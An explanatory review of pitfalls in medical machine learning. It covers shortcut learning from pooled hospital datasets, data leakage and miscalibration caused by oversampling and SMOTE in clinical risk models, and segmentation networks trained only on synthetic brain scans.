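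Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, retrained three published networks to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia, using COVIDx, a widely used dataset merged from five public repositories. The networks correctly classified 86% to 88% of COVIDx's own test images, but only 22% to 45% of 1,369 X-rays from a large teaching hospital in Leeds. Labeling every Leeds image as COVID-19 would have been correct 45% of the time.

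Source recognition is probably only part of the reason, because COVIDx also had poor labels. Its pneumonia class included 4,305 images from a collection that marks any opacity in the lungs, and only 264 of them were originally labelled as pneumonia. Its normal class excluded people with other lung diseases, whereas the Leeds comparison group excluded only patients with pneumonia. The Leeds task was therefore harder, and its images also came from unfamiliar machines. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

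### Adding a second hospital

In the COVID-19 sets, each source supplied one class. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the more common case, where every hospital has both sick and healthy patients but in different proportions. They used four public chest X-ray collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on held-out patients from the two hospitals. This design favours pooling because only the pooled network has trained on images from both hospitals.

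The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients (the sick and the healthy at each hospital), because a good average can hide a group in which the network misclassifies nearly everyone. Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the researchers kept the training set the same size by replacing some images from the first hospital with images from the second, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

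If hospital A has more pneumonia than hospital B, a network that uses the hospital as a cue will be more accurate for A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and less accurate for A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases where pooling did harm.

Worst-group accuracy depends on the cut-off, though, so it can fall without any change in how well a network ranks patients. The median was also very low to begin with, at 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, so these networks typically misclassified most of the patients in their worst group. Pooling did harm more often when the added hospital had a lower share of sick patients, and training on such data would make a network less likely to diagnose disease in any patient. Some of the loss may therefore come from a badly placed cut-off, which a hospital could adjust.

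### Breast MRI with a different mix of sources

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) trained two networks, WaveViT-Small and EfficientNet-B3, to decide whether a single slice of a breast MRI scan contains a tumour. For each network, they changed only the training images and kept the training procedure the same. The images came from a Duke University collection of 922 patients with invasive breast cancer and from fastMRI, a collection intended for research on image reconstruction. From fastMRI they used 90 patients with malignant tumours and 51 with negative scans. The external test used scans from MAMA-MIA, a multi-centre collection of 1,506 scans of patients about to start cancer treatment.

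In the first experiment, every tumour slice came from Duke and every tumour-free slice from fastMRI, so source and label were perfectly confounded. In the second, the researchers added tumour slices from fastMRI and tumour-free slices from Duke, a method they call class-wise mixing. For every 100 slices from the main source in each class, they aimed to include 40 from the second source, but fastMRI had too few tumour slices to reach this ratio.

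| Training set | Network | External accuracy | Tumour slices flagged | Tumour-free slices cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | WaveViT-Small | 50.5% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Confounded | EfficientNet-B3 | 52.7% | 99.5% | 6% |
| Mixed | WaveViT-Small | 84.6% | 96.5% | 73% |
| Mixed | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.8% | 99.7% | 78% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall reported there. The confounded networks labelled almost every external slice as a tumour. Dadrast and Usefi think these networks had most likely learned to recognise the source of the scans. That would be consistent with the result if MAMA-MIA's scans look more like Duke's than like fastMRI's.

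This is plausible, but accuracy at a single cut-off cannot show that the networks had learned nothing about tumours. Suppose a network gave every tumour slice a score of 0.99 and every tumour-free slice 0.95. At a cut-off of 0.5 its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUC would be 1 because every tumour slice scored higher than every tumour-free one. The paper gives no external AUC, so readers cannot tell whether the networks failed to detect tumours or detected them but scored every slice too high. A clinic could not use either kind of network as it stood, but the second would need only a new cut-off.

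Besides changing the link between source and label, mixing made the training set larger and more like the test set. In the confounded set, the tumour-free slices came from patients with negative scans. The tumour-free slices from Duke came from patients with cancer, from parts of the scan away from the tumour, and the MAMA-MIA test also used slices with and without tumours from each patient. Training a network only on Duke's slices, with and without tumours, would have shown how much the fastMRI images contributed, but the researchers did not do this.

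Mixing also did not remove the correlation between dataset and tumour. In the mixed training set, 89% of the Duke slices showed a tumour, compared with 38% of the fastMRI slices, so the rule "Duke means tumour" would still be right for about 80% of all slices. The experiment suggests that a network can transfer fairly well despite a strong correlation if there are enough counterexamples.

All of these results are for individual slices, so they are of little use for judging how well the networks would diagnose patients. Even the better network would produce about 22 false alarms in a scan with 100 tumour-free slices. Every patient in MAMA-MIA had a tumour, so the test cannot measure how often the network would raise a false alarm about a healthy woman. Dadrast and Usefi also give only one result for each network, without confidence intervals. They describe MAMA-MIA as independent of Duke but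 report no check for patients who appear in both, and public datasets sometimes overlap. Still, both networks improved so much that random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the change.

### Merged tables with filled-in columns

Merging tables of patient records gives a model another way to identify which dataset a row came from. Two datasets rarely record the same variables, and developers often fill a missing column with its median so that a standard model will accept every row. Every row from the dataset that lacked the column then has the same value in it.

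Suppose a developer merges data on people with diabetes from a clinic that measured blood glucose with data on healthy people from a survey that did not. If the developer fills in the survey's missing glucose values with 160, the clinic's median, a value of exactly 160 becomes an almost perfect sign of health. At a new clinic that fills gaps in the same way, any untested patient would look healthy.

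*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) merged 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 responses to a US telephone survey. Only the clinical records included blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months, so the survey rows, 72% of the total, were given the median of each. Only age and body mass index appeared in both sources, and age was in years in one and in 13 bands in the other, so most columns could reveal where a row came from. However, a row's source predicted diabetes only weakly. Diabetes rates were 8.5% in the clinical records and 13.9% in the survey, so ranking people by source alone would give an AUC of about 0.55.

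The researchers were more concerned about lost information. A model trained on the clinical records alone had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.848 for the merged model. They call this drop the "imputation paradox" and attribute the whole 0.130 difference to the filled-in values. But the first figure appears to be for people with known blood glucose, and the second mostly for people without it, whose diabetes is harder to predict. A model trained only on the survey had an AUC of 0.782.

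Their own results suggest that filling accounts for much less than 0.130. When they sent patients with real measurements to the clinical model and everyone else to the merged one, the overall AUC rose by only 0.0015. This comparison is also imperfect because an overall AUC depends partly on whether the two models' risk estimates are comparable. A fair test would score both models on the same clinical patients. A more elaborate filling method, which estimates each missing value from the person's other data, raised the merged model's AUC by less than 0.002. Nobody in the survey had a blood test, so the method had very little information on which to base its estimates.

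### Checking whether a model uses the source

A common check is to train a network to predict the source of each case, which it nearly always can. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease often encoded enough detail to distinguish perfectly between hospitals they had never seen. Success on this check therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the disease model uses it.

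Two checks are more informative: calculating how well the source alone predicts the diagnosis (0.861 for NIH and Mount Sinai) and scoring the model within each source. Both take minutes and need no new data. Scoring within each source is impossible for the padded COVID-19 sets, because a source with only one class has no pairs of sick and healthy patients to rank.

Leaving a whole source out of training is a stronger test. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained networks on pairs of large chest X-ray collections and tested them on a third. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR (from a hospital in Boston) and CheXpert (from Stanford) had an AUC of 0.82 on internal test images and 0.77 on NIH images. Networks trained on either collection alone scored 0.76 on the NIH images, so pooling added almost nothing. Networks trained on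 MIMIC-CXR and NIH had an AUC of 0.69 on CheXpert, compared with 0.73 for those trained on MIMIC-CXR alone. That merged set contained fewer than half as many images as the full MIMIC-CXR, which may explain some of the loss.

Some shortcuts also work on external data, so this test misses them. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' sex, their positioning and the direction of the X-ray beam carried over from one dataset to the other. Half of the performance had disappeared externally, and some of the rest could come from cues like these, so they concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected real signs of COVID-19. Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that some shortcuts transfer. Their network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images was right on 88% of images from Arkansas, but the one trained on images from Hannover was right on only 68%. The Arkansas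 collection contained only COVID-19 patients, though, so a network could also score well there by diagnosing COVID-19 often. Testing at several hospitals with different routines reduces the risk of missing shortcuts, and editing suspected features in the images can reveal shortcuts that those hospitals share.

### Estimating external performance from shuffled images

Ong Ly and colleagues propose a way to estimate external performance without external data. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. They then train the same type of network on the shuffled images. If the network still predicts the diagnosis on held-out shuffled images, it must be using something other than anatomy, such as the settings of the machine. The estimate subtracts this performance from the normal internal score:

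estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The 0.5 in the formula is the AUC of a model that does no better than chance. The researchers applied the method to X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge notes, shuffling words and letters in the notes. The table shows six of their eleven comparisons. Small differences from the formula are due to rounding.

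| Task and test | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Observed external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Scarring lung disease, CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Chest findings, MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest findings, CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Heart conditions, ECG | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
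| Hospital readmission, discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across all eleven comparisons, the estimate differed from the observed AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.17 for the internal score. However, the internal score was closer for networks trained on CheXpert. For the ECGs, the estimate indicated that the model was nearly useless, but its observed performance was moderately good.

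The formula assumes that whatever a network can learn from shuffled data is a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. On average this was about right, because networks trained on shuffled data had an AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled external data. The formula also assumes that the normal network relies on the shortcut as heavily as the shuffled one does. But the normal network can also learn from the anatomy, and it may rely on that instead, in which case the estimate will be too low. Shuffling also hides any shortcut that depends on arrangement, such as a patient's position in the frame, so a shuffled AUC near 0.5 does not rule out shortcuts. The method is useful as a warning when external data are unavailable, but it cannot replace them.

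### Weakening the link between source and diagnosis

Class-wise mixing requires the developer to find sources that can supply both classes. If the sources have both classes in different proportions, the developer can drop images until the proportions match. Compton and colleagues found that this balancing often helped, but it did not always undo the harm caused by adding a hospital's data. Some balanced datasets gave lower worst-group accuracy than both data from one hospital and unbalanced data from two.

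One likely reason is that matching the two datasets' pneumonia rates means discarding data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of their MIMIC-CXR images and 1.3% of their NIH images, so a developer would have to drop about four-fifths of MIMIC-CXR's pneumonia images or about four-fifths of NIH's images without pneumonia.

Repeating rare combinations avoids this loss. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared this rebalancing with several ways of changing the network. In their chest X-ray task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and 95% of the training images showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. They tested the networks on images with this correlation reversed. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46. Repeating images of women with fluid and men without it raised this to 0.84.

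Feature disentanglement splits the features that a network extracts from an image into two parts. The network predicts the disease from one part and the confounder (here the patient's sex) from the other, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the two. The method that did best overall combined rebalancing with a penalty on distance correlation, a measure that is zero only if two sets of values are independent. It scored 0.85 on the chest X-rays, which is no real improvement on rebalancing alone. The same penalty without rebalancing scored only 0.49, possibly because a good disease feature does correlate with sex in such lopsided data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because another penalty, based on mutual information, scored 0.85 without rebalancing. Adversarial training, here directed at the patient's sex, scored 0.64.

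The advantage of disentanglement was clearer in retinal scans, where the confounder was an artificial filter the researchers had applied to some images. With the correlation reversed, ordinary training scored 0.74, rebalancing 0.90 and the combined method 0.98. Disentanglement also removed more of the unwanted information. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict a patient's sex correctly 67% of the time from the features meant for the disease. With the combined method, this fell to 54%, close to chance.

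Müller and Berens did not use hospital as a confounder, and images from different hospitals may differ in many more ways than filtered and unfiltered images do. All their training sets also contained some counterexamples that rebalancing could repeat. There are none to repeat when one source supplies every sick patient and another every healthy one. In a simpler task with handwritten digits, the remedies brought no substantial gain until the correlation between the confounder and the label exceeded 85%. The results for chest X-rays were less regular, so 85% is not a safe limit for medical data.

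Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on images from the hospital that will use it. Ben Ahmed and colleagues took the network that had scored 0.38 and fine-tuned it on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Its performance on those two sources improved, but each source again supplied only one class, so the network could have improved just by learning to recognise the sources. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet shown that it used medically relevant features. Fine-tuning on images of sick and healthy patients from the same hospital would be a much better test.

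### When pooling helped

Pooling did not lower worst-group accuracy in 57% of the comparisons by Compton and colleagues, and it almost always raised accuracy for the worst group when the condition was an enlarged heart. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 2.5% to 17% across the four collections, so a network could have used the hospital as a cue for this condition too. The researchers suggest that the network relies less on the hospital here because an enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia. More data can also help when the first hospital has too few sick patients for a network to learn what the disease looks like.

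Pooling data from many hospitals may reduce the influence of each hospital's peculiarities. Ong Ly and colleagues cite a COVID-19 study that trained a model on data from 20 hospitals by federated learning, in which the images stay at each hospital and only model updates are shared. The study reported that the model achieved an AUC above 0.92 and generalized well to independent hospitals.

Even the pooled pneumonia network from 2018 may have been the best choice for a new hospital. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.725 for the NIH one, but the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few pneumonia cases. The pooled network had by far the largest generalization gap of the three, at 0.116, and the NIH network had the smallest, at 0.025, so choosing by smallest gap would have meant picking the network that did worst in Indiana.

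## Comparisons of resampling methods on clinical data

Developers who have too few sick patients can pool datasets, or they can resample a single hospital's records until there are as many sick patients as healthy ones. Resampling before setting aside the test cases causes data leakage, which makes the test result far too good. Developers can avoid this leakage by resampling only the training cases, but the resulting models usually overestimate risk.

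### How the methods work

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) illustrates three common resampling methods with 2,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have the event that the model should predict. Random undersampling keeps only those 100 and a random 100 of the other 1,900. Random oversampling keeps everyone and draws from the 100 with replacement until there are 1,900 cases with the event, so each of the 100 appears about 19 times. SMOTE also keeps everyone, but adds 1,800 interpolated cases instead of copies.

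Suppose the small class includes these women with malignant ovarian tumours:

| Woman | Age | Tumour diameter | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 mm | – |
| B | 44 | 80 mm | 20.4 |
| C | 35 | 50 mm | 11.2 |
| D | 50 | 64 mm | 10.8 |

Starting from A, SMOTE finds the nearest cases in the same class. Developers usually set the number of neighbours to five, but this example uses two, C and D. SMOTE picks one at random, say D, and takes the differences between D and A, which are 10 years and 4 mm. It multiplies both by the same random number between 0 and 1, say 0.3, and adds the results to A's values. The new case is a woman aged 43 with a tumour of 61.2 mm, labelled malignant. SMOTE repeats this from other starting cases until the classes are equal.

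The result depends on the units. With diameters in centimetres, A's two nearest neighbours would be B and C, so developers usually put all variables on a common scale first. SMOTE also suits only continuous variables, so a count of growths inside the tumour might come out as 2.4, which the developer must round. If the small class consists of scattered groups or contains outliers, a line between two sick patients can run through a region where nearly everyone is healthy.

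### Oversampling before the split

If a developer oversamples before splitting the data into training and test sets, woman A may end up in the test set while the artificial 43-year-old, made mostly from A's values, ends up in the training set. A model that has memorized the artificial case will classify A correctly even if it has learned nothing about tumours.

Random oversampling has the same effect. With 38 sick patients and 262 healthy ones, balancing the classes gives about seven copies of each sick patient. In ten-fold cross-validation, the chance that all seven copies of a patient fall into the same fold is about one in a million, so the model has almost always trained on an exact copy of each sick patient it is tested on.

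Researchers use a public collection of 300 electrohysterograms, recordings of the uterus's electrical activity made through electrodes on the abdomen, to predict which women will give birth before 37 weeks. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine learning studies of this collection, many with near-perfect results. They suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting the data into training and test sets. They rebuilt the methods of all 11, including more than fifty features of the recordings, and filled in missing details as favourably as they could. They then ran each method with oversampling before the split and after it.

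Seven of the 11 studies reported an AUC. The table leaves out one of them, which gave its AUC only for recordings from early in pregnancy. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE.

| Model and oversampling method | Published AUC | Re-run, oversampling before split | Re-run, oversampling after split | Re-run, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
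| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

In these six comparisons, the wrong order raised the AUC by 0.36 to 0.49. Across all 11 methods, the AUC with correct oversampling ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, and the best variant after tuning reached only 0.65. Vandewiele and colleagues could come close to the published scores only by oversampling first, although their re-runs cannot prove what the original researchers did.

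Later papers give quite different accounts of this result. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* (Nieto-del-Amor, Prats-Boluda and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a fall from an AUC of 85–99% to one below 65%. The 85% is an accuracy from one of the four studies that reported no AUC, and the lowest AUC with leakage was 92%. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) gives the bias as 3–10%. In the original study, that figure is the approximate gain from correct oversampling over no oversampling, which is unrelated to leakage. The actual bias from leakage is about ten times as large.

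Vandewiele and colleagues also tested the mistake of applying SMOTE before the split on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 cases with five random variables and labelled a random 10% of them positive. A model scored an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it after. Balancing the classes before the split makes eight out of nine positive cases artificial, in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by learning where SMOTE puts its cases.

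*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses the same preterm birth studies to demonstrate a check that is quicker than rebuilding the 11 studies. The check tests whether the published scores are possible given the number of cases and the validation procedure described.

Test data can still leak in other ways when resampling is done only after the split. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues resampled this way on a slightly larger collection of 326 recordings and reported an AUC of 0.945. But they chose their features by average performance over 200 random splits of the same recordings, and then seem to have tested the model on the held-out parts of those splits. If so, nearly every test recording influenced the choice of features. Given the scores of 0.47 to 0.62 above, this result should be confirmed on new patients.

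### The size of the error in other fields

Demircioğlu measured the same error in radiomics, where software turns a scan into numbers describing a tumour's shape and texture. He applied seven resampling methods to 15 public datasets, both before and inside five-fold cross-validation, and repeated this 30 times. Resampling before cross-validation instead of inside it inflated the AUC by up to 0.34 for methods that add cases, and by at most 0.04 for the two undersampling methods, which create no new cases.

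The inflation grew with the imbalance, because a smaller minority class needs more artificial cases. Demircioğlu suggests a rule of thumb that the AUC is inflated by 0.10 for each step in the ratio between the classes, until it approaches 1. He applied this to a study that claimed to detect bone metastases invisible to radiologists with an AUC of 0.85. The class ratio was about 2.3 to 1, so he estimates the true AUC at 0.65 to 0.70. This estimate is rough, because the effect varied between datasets and his most uneven dataset had a ratio of only 4 to 1. He also judged from their descriptions that five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with imbalance had probably made the mistake.

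In *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a 2024 study that reported 99% accuracy on 306,939 responses to a US health survey. About 8% of respondents had heart disease. Before splitting the data into training and test sets, the original researchers had applied SMOTE-ENN to the whole dataset, which grew to 472,485 records. SMOTE-ENN runs SMOTE and then deletes every case whose class differs from that of most of its neighbours. Their best model classified each person by the two most similar people in the training data, so it was well suited to exploiting near-copies of test cases there.

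| Model | Published accuracy | Reconstruction with leakage | SMOTE-ENN on training data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Eltawil and colleagues attribute the drop to leakage, which is surely part of the cause, but the leaky test set also contained far more sick people than the survey did, and the deletion step had removed ambiguous cases from it. If SMOTE had fully balanced the classes, that step must have deleted about 90,000 records. The deletions probably explain much of the fall for logistic regression, because it fits one smooth formula to everybody and so cannot memorise individual near-copies. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a model that predicted no heart disease for everyone would score 92%, which none of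 the corrected models reached.

Some researchers deliberately apply SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets, which is the wrong order. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Boosted Trees for Cancer Staging*, Eley, Hlaing and colleagues (2025) present SMOTE before and after the split as two strategies for staging lung cancer in 398 patients. They name data leakage as a risk of applying it before the split, but list as an advantage that the test cases then come from the same balanced distribution as the training cases. It is hard to see how this helps, since no clinic has patients from that distribution.

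### Overestimated risk after a correct split

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested what resampling does when there is no leakage. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. They trained logistic regression models on 2,695 of the women, with and without resampling, and tested them on the other 674. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every method.

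The predicted risks, however, differed greatly. Without resampling, they were about right on average. After resampling, the calibration intercept was between −1.32 and −1.50. The intercept is the amount that must be added to the log-odds of every prediction to make the average correct. An intercept of −1.5 means the predicted odds were about 4.5 times too high, so a woman with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of about 18%. The prior-odds correction for balanced classes, which uses only the prevalence, gives almost the same figure, −1.44. At cut-offs of 30% and above, the resampled models had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to refer nobody for specialised surgery than to follow the models.

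The researchers then simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and an event rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. They repeated each one 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. Resampling never raised the median AUC. At an event rate of 1%, the median intercepts after resampling were −4.5 or lower, which means the predicted odds were at least 90 times too high. Undersampling also lowered the AUC in many situations because it discarded so much data. With 2,500 patients and an event rate of 1%, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, too few to fit an ordinary regression with 24 predictors.

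More flexible methods might respond to resampling differently from logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) therefore compared six algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, testing each without resampling and with four kinds of resampling. Two of the algorithms always undersample internally. They simulated 18 situations, with events in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients, and generated 2,000 datasets for each.

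Models trained without resampling were, on average, calibrated as well as or better than resampled models in every situation, and resampled models generally overestimated risk. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the one notable exception when trained on randomly oversampled data. It stayed well calibrated in many of the simulations, but not when predicting the risk of death within 90 days on real data from 34,098 intensive care patients.

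The effect of resampling on the AUC depended on the algorithm. When only 2% of patients had the event, every kind of resampling raised the AUC for support vector machines and random forests but lowered it for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. The finding that resampling does not improve the AUC therefore holds well for logistic regression but not for every algorithm.

### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

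Recalibration adjusts a finished model's predictions to match observed outcomes. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues shifted all the log-odds by a constant estimated from the original training data, which brought the average predicted risk back to the right level in nearly all their simulations. Carriero and colleagues corrected the average in the same way, but this did not change the calibration slope. Both teams found slopes below 1 after SMOTE, which means that predictions were too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

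Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration could not always repair the models. However, they used the simplest method, adding a constant, which cannot change a slope. They note that the usual method, Platt scaling, also estimates a slope, so it might have worked where the simpler one failed. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated and the corrected ones generally did better.

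### Ten real datasets

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison on real patients. The researchers retrained models for ten clinical tasks with records from 605,842 patients, changing only the class proportions in the training data. The median AUC fell by 0.002 after random oversampling and by 0.01 after SMOTE, and showed no clear change after undersampling. They measured the accuracy of the predicted risks mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a task.

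| Task and share with the event | AUC: none / undersampling / SMOTE | Brier score: none / undersampling / SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Death from sepsis, 7.4% | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.067 / 0.226 / 0.225 |
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.089 / 0.212 / 0.198 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (AutoGluon), 4.0% | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.027 / 0.183 / 0.031 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, 1.85% | 0.88 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.016 / 0.118 / 0.020 |

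The sepsis models ranked patients equally well, but resampling more than tripled the Brier score. In the diabetes task, SMOTE made the ranking much worse but barely changed the Brier score, which shows that the score is a poor measure of ranking when an event is rare.

One of the ten comparisons has a doubtful baseline. The model of cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes overestimated the odds about 27-fold before any resampling, roughly what one would expect if its training had already given extra weight to the deaths. The overall result does not depend on this comparison. Andersen and colleagues tested only resampling to equal class sizes, and they note that a milder ratio, such as one to four, might distort the predicted risks less.

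### The case for resampling

Some researchers still defend resampling. The strongest results in its favour come from *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2023). They predicted unplanned readmission among 7,570 urology patients, 10% of whom returned within 30 days. Resampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.82 to as much as 0.96. The models overestimated risk, but the researchers argue that such models can still be useful where a clinic only needs to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

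The gain in AUC is probably an artifact of the validation method. Welvaars and colleagues set aside a test set before resampling, but they seem to have calculated the scores by cross-validation within each resampled training set, where near-copies of a case can appear in both the training and validation folds. The results fit this explanation because, as in radiomics, the large gains appeared only with methods that add artificial cases. The random forest's AUC was 0.83 with undersampling, 0.90 to 0.93 with SMOTE, and 0.96 with ADASYN.

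Their argument about yes-or-no decisions does not depend on those scores. A model trained on rare events seldom predicts a risk above 50%, so at that cut-off it misses most sick patients. The ovarian tumour model without resampling had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Resampling raised the sensitivity to about 70% and lowered the specificity to about 75%, a balance many doctors would prefer. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues got much the same result from the original model by lowering its cut-off to 19.2%, the prevalence in the training data. This required no retraining and left the predicted risks unchanged.

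Moving the cut-off also makes the developer state the basis for the decision. A 50% cut-off on a model trained on balanced data is roughly equivalent to using the prevalence as the cut-off on a model trained on the original data. At a prevalence of 19.2%, this means accepting about four false alarms for each cancer found, and at 1% it would mean accepting 99. These ratios depend on how common the disease is, but they should depend on how harmful a missed case and an unnecessary operation are. Resampling makes more sense if a program returns only a class and nobody can adjust its cut-off, or if the developer needs a vote between models. *Machine-Learning Predictive Tool for the Individualized Prediction of Outcomes* describes such a vote in a study of transplants for sickle cell disease. The developers drew 20 undersampled datasets, trained a model on each, and combined the predictions by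 vote, so that patients discarded from one dataset could still appear in another.

Another defence of resampling is that imbalance makes training itself go wrong. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* mistakenly claims that logistic regression favours the larger class because it minimises classification errors. Logistic regression fits probabilities, and in the simulations above it estimated average risk correctly even when only 1% of patients had the event. The worry is more reasonable for neural networks, which learn from small batches of cases. With a prevalence of 1%, a batch of 32 contains no sick patient 72% of the time. Still, resampling did not improve the neural network that Andersen and colleagues trained on 253,680 survey responses, 13.9% of them from people with diabetes. None of these comparisons included a network trained directly on images, so the question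 remains open for image models such as those for COVID-19, whose developers often balanced their classes.

Very small datasets may also be an exception. When Vandewiele and colleagues oversampled correctly, the AUC rose for all 11 methods, by 0.04 on average. But the dataset had only 38 preterm births, and most of the models remained close to chance. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites work in which a more varied form of oversampling improved the detection of rare surgical deaths. It also cites a review which found that the effects of resampling depend on the context.

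Some developers have already stopped resampling. *IHIT-BED*, a 2025 model that detects bacteria in the blood of emergency patients, was trained on data in which only 6.56% of cases were positive. Its developers kept that proportion, citing the reports of miscalibration.

Resampling looks most useful for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, which Andersen and colleagues studied with 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised the AUC of their random forest from 0.88 to 0.91, and Carriero and colleagues also found gains for random forests in simulations. Undersampling also discarded over 96% of the training data, so training takes much less computation. However, the predicted risks were far too high, and a summary measure of the share of alarms that are true across all cut-offs fell slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19. Recalibration could correct the risks but would not change that measure.

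## Models trained only on synthetic images and tested on real patients

Networks trained only on synthetic images have had very mixed results on real patients. One network trained without any real brain scans outlined brain structures almost as well as networks trained on real scans. But when researchers trained a widely used program for outlining structures in medical scans to find small brain bleeds, its score was more than two-thirds lower with synthetic training scans than with real ones. In theory, a network trained only on synthetic images could be wrong about every real image, although ordinary training on pictures of cats and bears did much better than that.

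### Simulating scans with deliberately wide variation

Developers can make training images by simulating a patient's anatomy and the machine that scans it. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021) did this for brain scans in *SynthSeg*. They wanted a network that could outline brain structures (segmentation) in scans from any hospital. This is difficult because an MRI scanner can produce several types of image. Fluid is dark in T1 scans and bright in T2 scans, two common types, so a network trained on T1 scans cannot handle T2 scans.

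The simulation starts from a label map, which divides a real person's brain into small cubes (voxels) and records which structure each voxel belongs to, but not its brightness. For each training image, the software picks a map at random, rotates, stretches and warps it, and gives every structure a random average brightness between 0 and 255. It then adds the grain and gradual brightness changes that real scanners produce, and blurs the result to imitate thick slices. The fluid may be brighter than the tissue around it in one image and darker in the next, so the network can't identify a structure by brightness alone and has to learn from shapes and positions.

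Domain randomization deliberately varies simulated training images so widely that many look unlike anything a real scanner would produce. If the simulated images differ from one another more than they differ from real scans, a real scan falls within the variation the model was trained on. *Pose-dependent weights and Domain Randomization for fully automatic X-ray to CT Registration* (2020) gives the same reasoning for X-rays.

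The usual score for segmentation is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both outlines) / (voxels in the network's outline + voxels in the expert's outline)

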